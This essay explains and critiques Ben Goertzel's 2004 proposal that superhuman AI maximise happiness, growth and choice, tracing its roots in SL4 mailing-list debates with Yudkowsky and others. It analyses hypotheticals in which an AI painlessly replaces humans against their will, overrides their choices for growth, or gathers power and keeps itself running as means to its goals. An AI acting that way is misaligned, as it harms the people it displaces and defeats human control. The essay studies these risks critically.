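# Growth, choice and joy: Ben Goertzel's proposed values for superhuman AI

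## The 2004 essay and the debate it came from

The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed Voluntary Joyous Growth in February 2004 as an ethical principle for AI far more intelligent than people. Its whole text is "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". He preferred it to rules that would require such AI to obey, serve or preserve human beings.

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, started from the belief that humanity's time as master of the Earth is almost certainly ending. He thought that unless people wreck their own civilisation first, they will share their region of the universe with powerful AI minds, and the nature of life and thought may change too. He asked what would make such a future good, and noted that any answer has to be abstract enough to apply beyond human society but specific enough to be meaningful.

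In 2004 Goertzel, a mathematician by training, was leading a team building Novamente, a network of many semi-autonomous software agents that worked on a shared store of knowledge. He hoped some later version would match and then pass human intelligence. He was also a regular on SL4, an email list run by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, where a few dozen enthusiasts and sceptics argued about superhuman AI. Many of the essay's ideas grew out of discussions on SL4, in private emails and in person.

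### The vocabulary

The AI programs in use at the time worked in narrow domains under human operators. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) remarked that if such a program did something immoral, some human was to blame for setting it up that way. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to think across many fields as people do, to act on its own account, so its morals would start to matter. Nobody had built one, and he said repeatedly that his ideas about AGI were speculation.

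Goertzel thought the subject urgent because of self-modification, an AI's rewriting of its own program. An AGI of roughly human ability could improve its own code, the improved version could do the same job better, and in theory intelligence would then grow exponentially. Futurists called this a "hard takeoff". Goertzel thought it plausible, but allowed that nobody could estimate the rate and that the process might hit unforeseen limits. Guesses at its length ran from minutes to years. The SL4 mailing list never settled the matter. In a passage that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Goertzel wrote that the list's main division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one, with true AI arriving gradually.

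The Singularity is the point at which technological progress becomes too fast for humans to follow. In 2002 Goertzel estimated from trend curves that it would arrive around 2040 to 2060. Two years later he wanted a word that did not depend on speed, so he borrowed "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick. A Transcension is a fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind. He compared it to the passage from proto-human animals to creatures with language, civilisation and rational thought. A Singularity is a rapid Transcension. The difference matters mostly for planning, because he thought a Transcension ten thousand years away was not worth worrying about now, whereas a Singularity would be close.

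Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for AI designed to be reliably benevolent towards humans. His long 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, carried a blurb from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The two men disagreed about a great deal, but they read each other's work.

The last term comes from the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. For example, a marble dropped anywhere inside a round bowl will roll about and come to rest at the bottom, which is the attractor. A system that reaches a strict mathematical attractor stays there forever, but Goertzel also included looser attractors that are only very likely to persist or that drift slowly. He called patterns that arise in many different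 complex systems "universal attractors", and he suspected that some ethical principles are among them. Much of the 2004 essay depends on this conjecture, which he illustrates with examples from evolution and society but does not support with measurement or proof.

### The argument of 2002

The debate behind the essay was already well under way in March 2002, when Yudkowsky asked how Novamente's goals worked. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) posted a draft from a book in progress. He explained that the system had a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and could be tuned so that other goals became means to it, roughly as Yudkowsky recommended. He doubted that this would last, because an AI might make a small mistake while rewriting itself, become slightly worse at judging what is friendly, and then start its next rewrite with that poorer judgement.

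By early May the debate had turned to method. Goertzel compared predicting an AI's future goals to predicting the weather from first principles, and he thought real study of the question would have to wait for AIs of, say, chimpanzee intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002) rejected the comparison in *Re: supergoal stability*. He wrote that a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself makes choices, and that an engineer who sees only drift has overlooked the forces that make the process more than drift.

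Goertzel's *Thoughts on AI Morality* appeared in the same weeks. He organised it around two questions: which moral systems are likely to survive over time among AGIs, and how people can build AGIs that will act on a moral system people consider desirable. To have something definite to think about, he drew up a list of values that he personally would like an AGI to hold. He wanted it to value

- diversity
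- the creation of new patterns
- the preservation of old patterns that have proved valuable
- its own health
- compassion, which he understood as indirectly feeling what others feel
- life, and the happiness of humans and other living or intelligent beings.

Goertzel did not claim that his list of values was complete or that everyone shared it. He said that by a "positive" force in the universe he meant one that accorded with his own value system.

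Goertzel included the item about health for a practical reason. He thought an AGI could in theory do without built-in self-regard, since it could work out that staying in good order helps it do good. But his team's early prototypes needed it, because a primitive system has to register at once that using up all its memory is bad and cannot be relied on to deduce this from the welfare of the universe.

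His division of the values into "Easy" and "Hard" mattered more for what came later. An Easy value is one that a program can measure mathematically from the start, such as how many new patterns it has produced or how diverse its stock of patterns is. In Novamente, the programmers had wired these to a component called PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the brain's pleasure signals, whose satisfaction the system tried to increase. Hard values depend on recognising life or happiness. An infant AGI would have to learn both concepts, and by then its mind might be too intricate for anyone to attach a value to the right place. Goertzel preferred to solve this through training. Human teachers would raise the system's pleasure directly when it was in the presence of living things and happy people, and over many repetitions it would come to value them. Novamente did not yet have the sight or hearing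 needed for this.

He guessed that the Easy values would survive repeated self-modification better than the Hard ones because they were more abstract, and that a narrow rule such as "be good to humans" would do worst of all. He therefore wanted the most abstract values at the top of an AGI's value system, with the more specific ones taught beneath them. Within days, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_* that goals usually centre on concepts of middling generality, the kind a person can still picture, and that friendliness is often easy to think about at that level. Even if the content of friendliness turned out to be mostly highly abstract, he saw no great difficulty in keeping it stable, so long as the AI kept getting feedback from experience and the abstract concepts stayed tied to concrete ones.

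### Seventeen days in 2004

Goertzel (2004) returned to the problem on 31 January 2004 in *Ethical theories*, where he asked the members of SL4 whether anyone knew of a theory that judged whole ethical systems rather than single acts. His model was the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a scientific theory is best assessed as part of the "research programme" it belongs to, and that a good programme makes surprising predictions that come true and absorbs new data without elaborate patching. Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to develop an ethical system unlike any human one, and he wanted an equivalent test to tell good systems from bad ones.

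Goertzel could think of three marks of a good ethical system. It goes together with progressive science, the people living under it would endorse it in free discussion (an idea he took from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), and it helps the person who holds it to grow psychologically. He said he had been hoping for something more interesting.

Two days later, in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) separated specific rules, such as a ban on killing, from the ethical systems that generate them, and both from abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe. For the abstract level, he combined growth, which list member Jef Allbright had proposed, with an abundance of positive experience, which another member had proposed, and named the result the Principle of Joyous Growth. Goertzel thought valuing positive experience alone would favor a universe consisting of one endless,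 mindless orgasm, but that adding growth removed the obvious stupidity. He treated freedom and diversity as extras that one could add "if you want".

The essay followed on 17 February. Choice, which had been an optional addition on 2 February, was now one of three named values. Goertzel had also become more critical of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. On 2 February he described it as a reasonably good ethical system, compatible with Joyous Growth, that needed the broader principle underneath it. By the 17th he strongly suspected that no AI could improve itself radically and still hold to the human-centred ideal he thought Friendly AI was based on.

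The new principle is shorter than the 2002 list. Growth replaces diversity and new patterns, and joy replaces the happiness of living beings. Goertzel dropped compassion because he had come to think that it follows, at least in moderation, from the other values. He also dropped the preservation of old patterns. When Philip Sutton, who had read a draft, objected, Goertzel replied that he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. The change has a drawback that he does not discuss. Happiness had been one of the Hard values, which were difficult to define for a machine and less likely to survive when the machine rewrote itself. In 2004 Goertzel made it a top value alongside growth and dropped the distinction between Easy and Hard values.

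### Three possible futures

Whether any of this matters depends on how much the road to a Transcension affects what lies beyond it. Goertzel listed three possibilities:

1. There are many different post-Transcension states, and present choices affect which one comes about.
2. Whatever people do now, mind and reality will settle into the same state, a single attractor.
3. Humans will merely join a domain that other minds already occupy, and the manner of their arrival will make no significant difference to it.

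If all paths lead to one state, or if humans are latecomers to somebody else's world, the only ethical decision left is whether that destination is better than a future with no Transcension, and so whether to pursue or avoid it. Asking which values to give an AI is useful only if present choices shape the outcome. Goertzel makes this point himself, but a few lines later he introduces his discussion of how to encourage a good outcome with the words "In the case that Option 3 above holds". This is apparently a slip for the first possibility, since under the third there would be nothing to encourage.

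He admitted that he had no idea how to assign probabilities to the three possibilities. The proposal can still hold, because choosing values carefully can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to affect the outcome. If the outcome is fixed anyway, little effort is wasted.

His own theory of attractors raises a more awkward problem. If the universe pulls minds strongly towards joy, growth and choice, the situation is closer to the second possibility, where an AI would arrive at those values whatever its makers had put in. If the pull is weak, the makers' choice matters, but there is less reason to think that the chosen values will last. Goertzel needs a pull somewhere in between. He allows that universal attractors may contradict one another, in which case the starting point could decide which of them prevails, but he leaves open how such a conflict would play out.

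### The proposal

Goertzel recommended building an AGI with happiness, growth and choice among its goals and, as far as possible, in the workings of its mind. He also recommended teaching it a specific ethical system consistent with those values and letting it improve itself. He nicknamed this approach "AI Buddha". The alternative he took seriously was "AI Big Brother", a stable AI that would not improve itself and would keep humans from developing dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but wanted experiments on simpler systems before anyone committed to it.

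The proposal is open to dispute on three counts. First, Goertzel called choice as much of "a can of worms" as happiness, and it is not obvious that a machine could follow instructions worded so loosely. Second, people might fare badly under the proposal. He conceded that joy and growth alone would probably not preserve the human race, and even with choice added, the AI would still weigh a human's wishes against other considerations. Third, he bet that abstract values would survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself and that rules about humans would not, but in 2004 he could support this only with intuition.

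## Joy, growth and choice: what each means and why all three

Goertzel arrived at his three values by ruling out outcomes he disliked. He started with the simplest candidate, happiness, and imagined a universe with as much of it as possible. He disliked that universe, so he added growth to exclude it. He also disliked what happiness and growth together would still permit, so he added choice.

Goertzel did not regard this derivation as a proof. He argued that reason can show how well a set of rules serves a principle but cannot choose the principle, because reasoning has to start from premises. The philosopher David Hume found the starting point in human nature, and Buddhist thought finds it in a "higher self" that recognises its connection with the rest of the universe. Goertzel thought both were partly right, and conjectured that some principles convince people because they are universal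 attractors. The derivation rests on his reactions to imagined futures, so a reader who does not mind a particular future has no reason to accept the value that excludes it. Goertzel knew that his culture had shaped these reactions. He wrote that American culture focuses on individual choice, progress and hedonism more than many others do, and that he was projecting it onto the transhuman future.

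### Happiness alone

Goertzel used "happiness" and "joy" for the same value. He used the name Cosmic Hedonism for the view that this value matters above everything else. A cosmic hedonist wants the largest possible total of happiness in the cosmos. Goertzel admitted that defining happiness is a serious problem, but he thought a hedonist could leave it to the AI, which would find out what happiness is and then maximise it.

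His objection from SL4, which he now called the problem of the "universal orgasm", would hold even with a perfect definition of joy. He conceded that everyone may in a sense want a universe that is one wave of ecstasy, but said it could mean the end of mind, intelligence, life and humanity.

Goertzel associated this future with Metaqualia, a poster on the SL4 mailing list whom he described as less concerned than other futurists with human life or humaneness. He joked that he enjoyed enjoying himself, but said that Metaqualia's "eternal orgasm" did not appeal to him so much. The view deserves a more serious response. The philosopher David Pearce later defended something close to it in a passage that appears in Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019). Utilitronium is a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. Many people recoil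 from the idea because a mind in that state would have no sense of being anyone in particular. Pearce answers that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it, and that men in particular tend to find it too short and too rare. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense bliss to stop if it were available without end.

A hedonist can also ask what growth and choice are good for. People value new ideas and the freedom to run their own lives largely because these make their lives go better. If that is the only reason, growth and choice are just means, and they would add nothing of value to a universe that already had all the bliss it could hold.

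Pearce's evidence, though, comes from short episodes in lives that contain much else. It is also weaker than it seems, because a state that removed the capacity to want anything different would pass his test whether or not it was good. The two sides disagree about whether the value of a life depends only on how it feels or also on what the person living it wanted. Goertzel assumes, without arguing for it, that what people wanted counts.

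### Adding growth

Goertzel's first fix was the Principle of Joyous Growth, "Maximize happiness but also maximize growth". He defined growth very generally: "Increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe". By that definition, a new species, theorem or kind of music would count as growth. A constant scream of ecstasy adds no new pattern, so the principle excludes it.

Growth rules out a universe that stands still, but it does not guarantee that anybody in the universe thinks. Goertzel pointed out that a universal orgasm would still qualify if the amount of pattern in the universe kept increasing, and his definition does not require the patterns to be minds or belong to them. When he first stated the principle on SL4, two weeks before the essay, he explicitly wanted growth in both "the sentient and unsentient parts of the world". A universe of thoughtless bliss in which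 ever more elaborate crystals kept forming would therefore satisfy both halves of the principle.

Goertzel noted that nobody can always maximise two quantities at once, so an AI would have to maximise some weighted average of them, and different weights would lead to different outcomes. He counted all of these as versions of Joyous Growth. If happiness has nearly all the weight, static ecstasy can again score highest.

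Goertzel accepted that Joyous Growth is consistent with annihilating unhappy or unproductive minds and putting "better" ones in their place, so long as the process is painless, and this outcome troubled him most. Joyous Growth values the total amount of happiness and pattern in the universe, regardless of who is happy or who creates the patterns. If the matter and energy that sustain an unhappy mind that produces little could instead sustain a happier and more inventive one, replacing the mind would raise both totals. Human beings are obvious candidates for replacement because they are far from maximally happy; as Goertzel put it, "we are basically begging to be transcended".

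### Adding choice

Goertzel explained the third value, choice, as meaning that sentient beings should be allowed to choose their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation over happiness and growth. This gives an AI a reason not to replace a mind that wants to go on existing. Because dissolving a "bad" mind would now go against one of the AI's values, Goertzel expected the AI to want to help such minds grow and become joyful.

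Goertzel later used Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which a swarm of robots looks after humanity, to illustrate what happens without choice. He said the robots' tragic flaw was to value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all.

Goertzel changed his wording of the choice value slightly between the SL4 post and the essay. In the post, where choice was still an optional extra, he asked for "more experiences of free-choice for sentient minds". An AI could meet that request by giving people endless decisions to make inside a simulation while it settled everything important itself. The essay's wording, about beings choosing their own destiny, is harder to satisfy this way. Goertzel referred readers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* on the question of what free choice is. He found its treatment of free will clear and convincing, although he did not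 accept Dennett's reductionist view of consciousness. He redefined all three values in his cosmist writings a few years later.

Goertzel treated choice as one of three factors that may contradict one another, not as an absolute right. He said that somebody has to weight and moderate the three. He also thought that free choice for everyone is impossible because human wills conflict so much. So when choices conflict, he proposed that the AI back whichever would add more to the happiness and growth of the universe.

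Suppose one person wants to build a town in a valley and another wants the valley left empty. An AI following the rule would estimate how much happiness and growth each plan would bring to the universe, including the loser's disappointment, and back the plan with the larger total. The second person's choice would not count in itself, because the first person has made a choice too. So whenever people's choices conflict, the rule reduces to Joyous Growth. This will happen often, because most important choices affect other people.

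### A worked example

Goertzel gave no weights or numbers, so the scores below are illustrative. They rate three futures from 0 to 10 on each value. In "static bliss", the universe is in a single, unchanging state of ecstasy. In "replacement", an AI painlessly replaces humans, against their will, with happier and more creative minds. In "coexistence", new minds flourish and humans who want to stay human can, though this slightly reduces happiness and growth.

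| Future | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Happiness only | Happiness and growth, equal weights | All three, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static bliss | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** | 5 | 3.3 |
| Replacement | 9 | 10 | 2 | 9 | **9.5** | 7 |
| Coexistence | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | **8.3** |

Static bliss scores highest if only happiness counts. Replacement scores highest if happiness and growth count equally, and coexistence does if all three values count equally. This is a simplified version of Goertzel's derivation, in which each value he adds changes which future is best.

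Which option scores higher depends on the weights. Let *w* be the share of the total weight given to choice, with the rest split equally between happiness and growth. Replacement then scores 9.5 − 7.5*w*, and coexistence scores 8 + *w*. Coexistence scores higher only when *w* is above 1.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 18%. An AI that gave choice a weight of 15% would therefore replace the humans, even though it held all three of Goertzel's values.

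A similar calculation applies one step earlier, when happiness and growth are the only values. Static bliss scores higher than replacement if happiness has more than about 91% of the weight, so Joyous Growth excludes the universal orgasm only if growth has enough weight.

The scale matters as much as the weights. A score out of 10 caps growth, but Goertzel's definition doesn't, and superhuman minds might produce vastly more pattern if no matter were set aside for humans. If replacement scored 100 on growth instead of 10, and nothing else changed, choice would need about 87% of the weight for coexistence to win. No fixed weight can protect human choices against every possible amount of growth unless growth also has an upper limit or counts for less as it accumulates.

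The rule for conflicts raises another difficulty. Suppose the AI wants to use the humans' matter for something else, and its wish counts as a will like theirs. The rule then compares only happiness and growth, because the humans and the AI are in conflict. Replacement scores 19 on those two values and coexistence scores 16, so under the rule the AI should replace the humans. Coexistence scores higher on the same figures if all three values are averaged with equal weights.

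Goertzel wrote that even if an AI found a more joyful and productive use for the mass-energy devoted to humans, humans' choices would "still be respected and figured into the equation". That sounds more like the weighted average than the conflict rule, though respecting a choice is a stronger commitment than figuring it into an equation. He did not say whether an AI's own wishes can be one side of a conflict, which greatly affects how much the value of choice protects humans.

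### Compassion as a consequence

Goertzel considered making compassion a fourth principle, since he thought it was in a sense the root of all ethics. He left it out to keep the set minimal.

Goertzel gave two reasons for thinking that the other values already produce compassion. The first is that being good to others is generally an effective way to get them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe. The second is that choice counts against dissolving minds, which makes helping them the better course. The first reason is weak where compassion matters most, because it gives an AI no motive to be kind to those who have nothing to contribute. Goertzel had raised this worry himself in his 2002 essay on AI morality, asking why an AGI should value humans if it could create equally complex creatures with hardly any effort. The second reason covers people who are of no use to the AI, but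 its strength depends on how much weight choice carries.

In 2002 Goertzel took compassion to mean indirectly feeling what others feel, but in 2004 he derived helpful behaviour. An AI could behave helpfully for either of his two reasons without feeling anything.

Goertzel also gave an evolutionary argument for compassion. He thought each member of a small tribe benefits from being kind to the others, related or not, because kindness keeps them alive and healthy. Natural selection would therefore produce compassion wherever minds that make their own choices are complex enough to cooperate. This compassion would be moderate, unlike the absolute compassion he associated with the Buddha or Mother Teresa. The argument leaves out members who accept kindness and give none in return. They would do best of all unless the others noticed and reacted.

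He admitted that a large modern society is a harder case, and that a population of rational minds placed in one might never evolve much compassion. He suspected that such a society would collapse into anarchy and then form tribes, and that compassion would evolve again. He gave no historical example. Even if he was right about humans, a single AI much more powerful than everyone around it does not depend on its neighbours as a member of a tribe does, so it would not be under similar pressure to develop compassion.

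Goertzel returned to the question in a later essay, *Universal Ethics*, where he treated human compassion as one example of a much more general sympathy between patterns that is also present in evolution. He concluded that some compassion is natural and inevitable, but not that everyone should be as compassionate as possible. He said that one has to specify a goal before saying how anyone ought to act. He proposed freedom, growth and joy, and asked what degree of compassion would serve them best, so on his account there can be too much compassion as well as too little.

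### Sutton's objection

Philip Sutton had noticed that the draft left out the value of sustaining and preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and admitted that it was not very important to him. He listed things he was attached to, including his family, his pets, Jimi Hendrix CDs, Haruki Murakami's novels and pinon pine trees. He thought he should be able to keep them because he chose to and because they made him happy, not because they were old.

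Under Goertzel's three values, a forest or an ancient language is safe if some sentient being cares about it. Anyone who thinks its disappearance would be a loss even if nobody minded needs a fourth value like Sutton's. Growth partly protects such things, since destroying a complex pattern subtracts from the total, but it gives no reason to object when something more complex replaces the pattern.

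Goertzel did not think the omission would matter much in practice. The universe is large, and he thought many parts of it are probably not very important to anyone, so there should be room to keep the most important patterns and build new ones elsewhere. Growth and Nostalgia conflict only in a "full" universe, where every piece of mass-energy belongs to a pattern that somebody wants to keep. In that case he would choose growth, but he doubted that such a universe would ever exist.

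Goertzel may have overestimated how full the universe must be before the two values conflict, because any particular place, such as the Earth, can fill up long before the whole universe does. An AI trying to maximise growth would also always have a reason to use whatever matter was nearest.

### Rules that will be accepted

The most probing alternative came from Rafal Smigrodzki, another SL4 member, in a discussion Goertzel started by asking how to judge whole ethical systems. In *RE: Ethical theories*, Smigrodzki (2004) complained that most of the proposals so far judged ethical systems by whether they served "goals that suit our fancy", and gave joyous growth as an example. He wanted a test that did not depend on the desires of the person applying it.

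Smigrodzki modelled the test on science. Goertzel had quoted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should create conjectures with greater empirical support than earlier ones. Smigrodzki preferred "Create conjectures that come true". Whether a conjecture comes true depends on the universe and not on the scientist's hopes. His equivalent for ethics was "Formulate rules which will be accepted". Just as science predicts what will happen, this "predictive ethics" would predict what people or other sentient beings will consider right. By this test, an ethical system is better if its rules are widely and stably accepted and worse if they are rejected, which can include the physical disappearance of everyone who follows them.

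Smigrodzki expected readers to find this fatalistic or circular. He answered that predictive ethics had led him to reject attractive ideas that cannot work, such as giving unlimited resources to everyone who asks, and to think that the best rules come from careful study of what sentient beings want and how their wants interact with the physical world. So the test could change someone's mind, unlike a tautology. It also avoids a weakness that Goertzel had conceded in his own method, that the choice of a first principle is not rational.

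Goertzel replied that Smigrodzki's rule comes very close to Voluntary Joyous Growth once one spells out what it requires. His argument has three steps.

1. Only minds with wills of their own can accept or reject a rule, so there has to be a community of such minds. This brings in choice.
2. One meaning of happiness is the state of a mind that gets to determine enough of its destiny by its own free choice. A community living under rules that it accepts is therefore happy.
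3. Minds sometimes accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. To prevent this, the community's knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness have to keep increasing, and this is a kind of growth.

The only real difference Goertzel saw was that growth happens in the universe at large under his own principle, and in the minds that accept the rules under the expanded version of Smigrodzki's.

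Goertzel admitted that Smigrodzki might not want his rule elaborated so much, and much of the elaboration is Goertzel's own. Smigrodzki's test does not require anyone to keep a community in existence, so a system could score well even if its followers had wiped out everyone who disagreed. Goertzel also added the requirement that minds become wiser. A rule that people accept out of ignorance would still pass Smigrodzki's test, provided that the acceptance is wide and lasting.

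The second step creates a problem for Goertzel's own principle. If happiness is what a mind has when it determines its own destiny, then the mindless universal orgasm was never happy, and Cosmic Hedonism does not lead to it. It is also hard to see how a being could freely choose unhappiness, which was his example of what choice is supposed to protect. The derivation works only if happiness means a pleasant feeling, but in the reply to Smigrodzki it has to mean something closer to self-determination.

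Smigrodzki responded with an even more abstract version of his rule. In Goertzel's paraphrase, it requires only a set of goals and rules that would achieve those goals if people followed them. Goertzel objected that a psychopath's consistent plan would pass this test, although hardly anyone else would accept it. He concluded that the earlier version's moral content had come from the word "accepted", because the idea of acceptance contains the idea of choice.

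### Ranking choice first

Goertzel said his expanded version of Smigrodzki's rule differs slightly from Voluntary Joyous Growth because it puts choice ahead of joy and growth. Minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth matter only when choices conflict. He called this Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism.

The case for ranking choice first is that it offers people a guarantee. Under Voluntary Joyous Growth, a large enough gain in joy or growth can justify overriding someone's choice. If choice comes first, an AI cannot override a person's choice for any amount of growth, as long as no other will opposes that choice. This avoids the problem in the worked example, where a growth score of 100 raised the weight needed on choice to 87%. The guarantee holds only if the AI's own wishes do not count as an opposing will, because both versions settle conflicts between wills by joy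 and growth.

Goertzel objected to ranking choice first. He imagined a future in which all the minds in the universe decide to live alone in video-game worlds of their own choosing. Because their choices never conflict, joy and growth would never count, and these minds could make themselves unhappy and refuse every opportunity for growth for ever. He preferred the greater flexibility of three weighted values. He also suspected, without arguing for it separately, that the weighted version was closer to being a powerful attractor.

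A defender of choice could reply that the players have what they want and are harming nobody, and that Goertzel had already said beings should be free to choose stagnation. His flexibility matters here only if it lets an AI sometimes act against the players' wishes for the sake of joy and growth. He did not say what the AI would do to them. The same flexibility would let an AI override people who wanted to stay human, so it is hard to welcome it for the players without worrying about it for those people.

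### Making humanity survive

The last alternative in the essay, which Goertzel called Human Preservationism, puts the survival of the human species above everything, including what humans want. It allows superhuman minds to exist, but it does not allow humans to stop being human, even if every one of them wants to. On 2 February Goertzel had described a related but less strict position, the Principle of Human Stability: "Preserve the current way of life for humans as closely as possible". He thought it was about as compatible with Joyous Growth as the goals of witchcraft are with those of science.

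Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist who held this view, and remarked that transhumanists tend to care a great deal about freedom, but he called it perfectly consistent. The best argument for it is that the end of the species could not be undone. One generation would be deciding for all the later ones, perhaps on the advice of minds clever enough to talk it into anything, and a ban would keep the question open. But the ban would also force people to remain human against their will, possibly for ever, which is a serious harm to impose when their choice might not be a mistake. Voluntary Joyous Growth would instead let a species end itself if that was truly its choice.

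Goertzel found Cautious Developmentalism, a milder variation on Human Preservationism, more appealing. It says that if things are basically good, people should keep them that way and explore changes only very cautiously. Human life would stay roughly as it is while slow, careful research into Transcension technologies continued. In its most extreme form, the view would leave the decision to future generations. It keeps most of the appeal of Human Preservationism because it guards against an irreversible mistake without prohibiting change forever. In practice, Goertzel recommended a mixture of Cautious Developmentalism and Voluntary Joyous Growth.

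At the end of the essay, Goertzel voted for Voluntary Joyous Growth, but he said he was also strongly drawn to the version that ranks choice first and to pure Joyous Growth. He hoped a broad group of people would make the decision, rather than one person or a small research team. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted an American-style democratic process to settle such questions, but Goertzel was not sure this was the best approach. He left other methods for another essay.

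## Why Goertzel preferred abstract values to rules about humans

Goertzel objected to rules such as "be nice to humans" mainly on practical grounds. He doubted that such a rule would last after an AI had rewritten itself many times, and he thought a principle as general as Voluntary Joyous Growth had a much better chance. He also had moral reservations about centring an AI on humans, but in the 2004 essay he called his doubt that such rules would last his essential complaint against Friendly AI.

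### Principles, systems and rules

When Goertzel separated moral rules from ethical systems and abstract principles on SL4 in February 2004, he borrowed a division from the philosophy of science. He put the overall aim of science at the top, using Popper's maxim about conjectures with greater empirical support. The next level down holds the large traditions of work that Lakatos called research programmes and the historian Thomas Kuhn called paradigms. Each particular theory belongs to one of these traditions.

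| Level | In science | In ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract principle | Popper's maxim | Voluntary Joyous Growth |
| System | A research programme or paradigm | Friendly AI, or the everyday ethics of modern Americans |
| Particular | A single theory | "Don't kill people" |

An ethical system in this scheme contains both rules and procedures for making new ones, so it can deal with unforeseen situations. A rule has meaning only within its system, and systems change. Goertzel described modern American ethics as a web of compromises that largely promotes happiness, progress and choice. He had no doubt that a rather different web would replace it within a couple of hundred years, with or without a Transcension.

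Goertzel concluded that nobody can fairly judge such a system by a single verdict. For the same reason, people cannot ask a superhuman mind to reach a particular verdict in a particular case, only to follow some ethical system that tends to move in accordance with the chosen principle.

That is a large concession. Lakatos wanted scientists to be patient with a research programme that gets some results wrong, because a good programme may account for them later. But if an AI's ethical system gets a result wrong, people may die, and no later improvement in the system will help them. Under Goertzel's scheme, a fatal mistake of this kind would not show that the AI had abandoned its principle.

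The comparison with science is weakest at the top level. Goertzel thought that essentially everyone in science accepts Popper's maxim, even if they interpret it differently. He knew that ethics has no equivalent principle that everyone accepts, since some people would rather preserve the present human way of life than spread joy and growth. He also pointed out that even when people agree on a principle, many different systems could plausibly serve it, and it is often unclear how to choose between them.

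### Why he expected rules to disappear

Goertzel's central conjecture was that the more abstract a principle is, the more likely it is to survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself. He thought a rule like "Don't kill humans" was too specific to last. He also objected to Yudkowsky's idea of humaneness, which is roughly what humans wish they were rather than what they are. He saw it as a big, messy network of habits and beliefs that wasn't crisp enough to serve as a principle.

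Goertzel gave his fullest reasons in 2002, and one of them came from human history. He distinguished basic values, which most people share, from derived values, which vary between cultures and often look arbitrary. Nearly everybody values human life, for example, but most Americans accepted capital punishment while many other nations considered it barbaric. Americans had also stopped treating a woman's adultery as the grave offence it was 150 years earlier, although their biology had hardly changed. He thought that if humans cannot keep their rules fixed for that long, it would be foolish to expect an AGI built on different principles to arrive at those rules by itself.

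The examples support that last point well, but they are weaker evidence for the conjecture, because the phrase that lasted in each case was broad enough to cover opposite practices. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment can both say that they value human life. An AI could keep a value in this sense through a thousand rewrites while its treatment of people changed completely. Human cultures were also not trying to keep their values fixed, whereas an AI might be. Yudkowsky had argued that a system whose top goal was Friendliness would rewrite itself in ways that made it more Friendly. Goertzel conceded that nobody had a theory good enough to calculate the odds that this would fail. He guessed that they were extremely high, while Yudkowsky apparently guessed that they were fairly low.

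Goertzel's other reason came from his own theory of mind, which he called the dual network. He believed that the concepts in a mind form a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones higher up, and that control roughly follows the same order. The part of a mind that deals with animals in general, say, would have a good deal of influence over the parts that deal with cats and dogs. There are also many links across and up the hierarchy. Applied to values, the theory gives this argument:

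1. Values are part of the network, so in a mind with a natural structure the abstract values sit at the top and govern the specific ones.
2. Friendly AI reverses this order. It puts a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top and treats general aims, such as creating new ideas, as means to it.
3. Self-modification tends to bring a mind back to the natural structure, so an AI that starts with the reversed order will sooner or later overturn its own values.
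4. An AI that starts with abstract values at the top has no such upheaval ahead of it, and its values are therefore likelier to last.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, but Goertzel had no example of a mind that had rewritten itself in this way. He admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis he had pieced together intuitively from several disciplines. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the argument shows only that something abstract should be at the top, and gives no reason to prefer joy, growth and choice to any other set of abstract values. In 2004 he tried to give a reason by claiming that the universe tends towards these three, an idea that became part of his cosmism.

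In 2004 Goertzel still presented the conjecture as an intuition. He wrote that how AI goals behave under repeated self-modification was basically unknown, and he bet that experiments on simple self-modifying AIs would support him. He also warned that such experiments could provide only limited evidence, because a Transcension would by its nature make earlier expectations obsolete.

### Would an AI seek power?

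Goertzel distinguished his complaint from a more familiar objection to Friendly AI, that any AI with enough intelligence and power will seize all the computing power in the universe. He called this the "Megalomaniac AI" scenario and attributed the idea mainly to people's habit of imagining machines as human.

His answer used the idea of an attractor again. A system may have several attractors, and the set of starting points that lead to a particular one is its basin of attraction. Goertzel allowed that megalomania might be an attractor, because an AI that had begun to grab power would be hard to stop. But he thought its basin was small, so an AI would probably end up there only if somebody had programmed it with a lust for power from the start.

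He added that a programmed lust for power would probably survive repeated rewriting, because it is simple and abstract. His conjecture therefore implies that abstractness would protect a terrible value just as well as a good one, so much depends on which values the people who build the first AGI choose.

The main weakness of the argument is that an AI built without any lust for power can still have a reason to gather it. Computers, energy and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Goertzel described this kind of reasoning himself in 2002, when he explained that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would keep itself alive because staying alive would help it to be friendly later. An AI that wanted to maximise growth would have an even more direct reason to gather power, since it would need matter and energy to make new patterns. The value of choice would count against taking control of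 other people or their resources, but how strongly would depend on the weight it was given.

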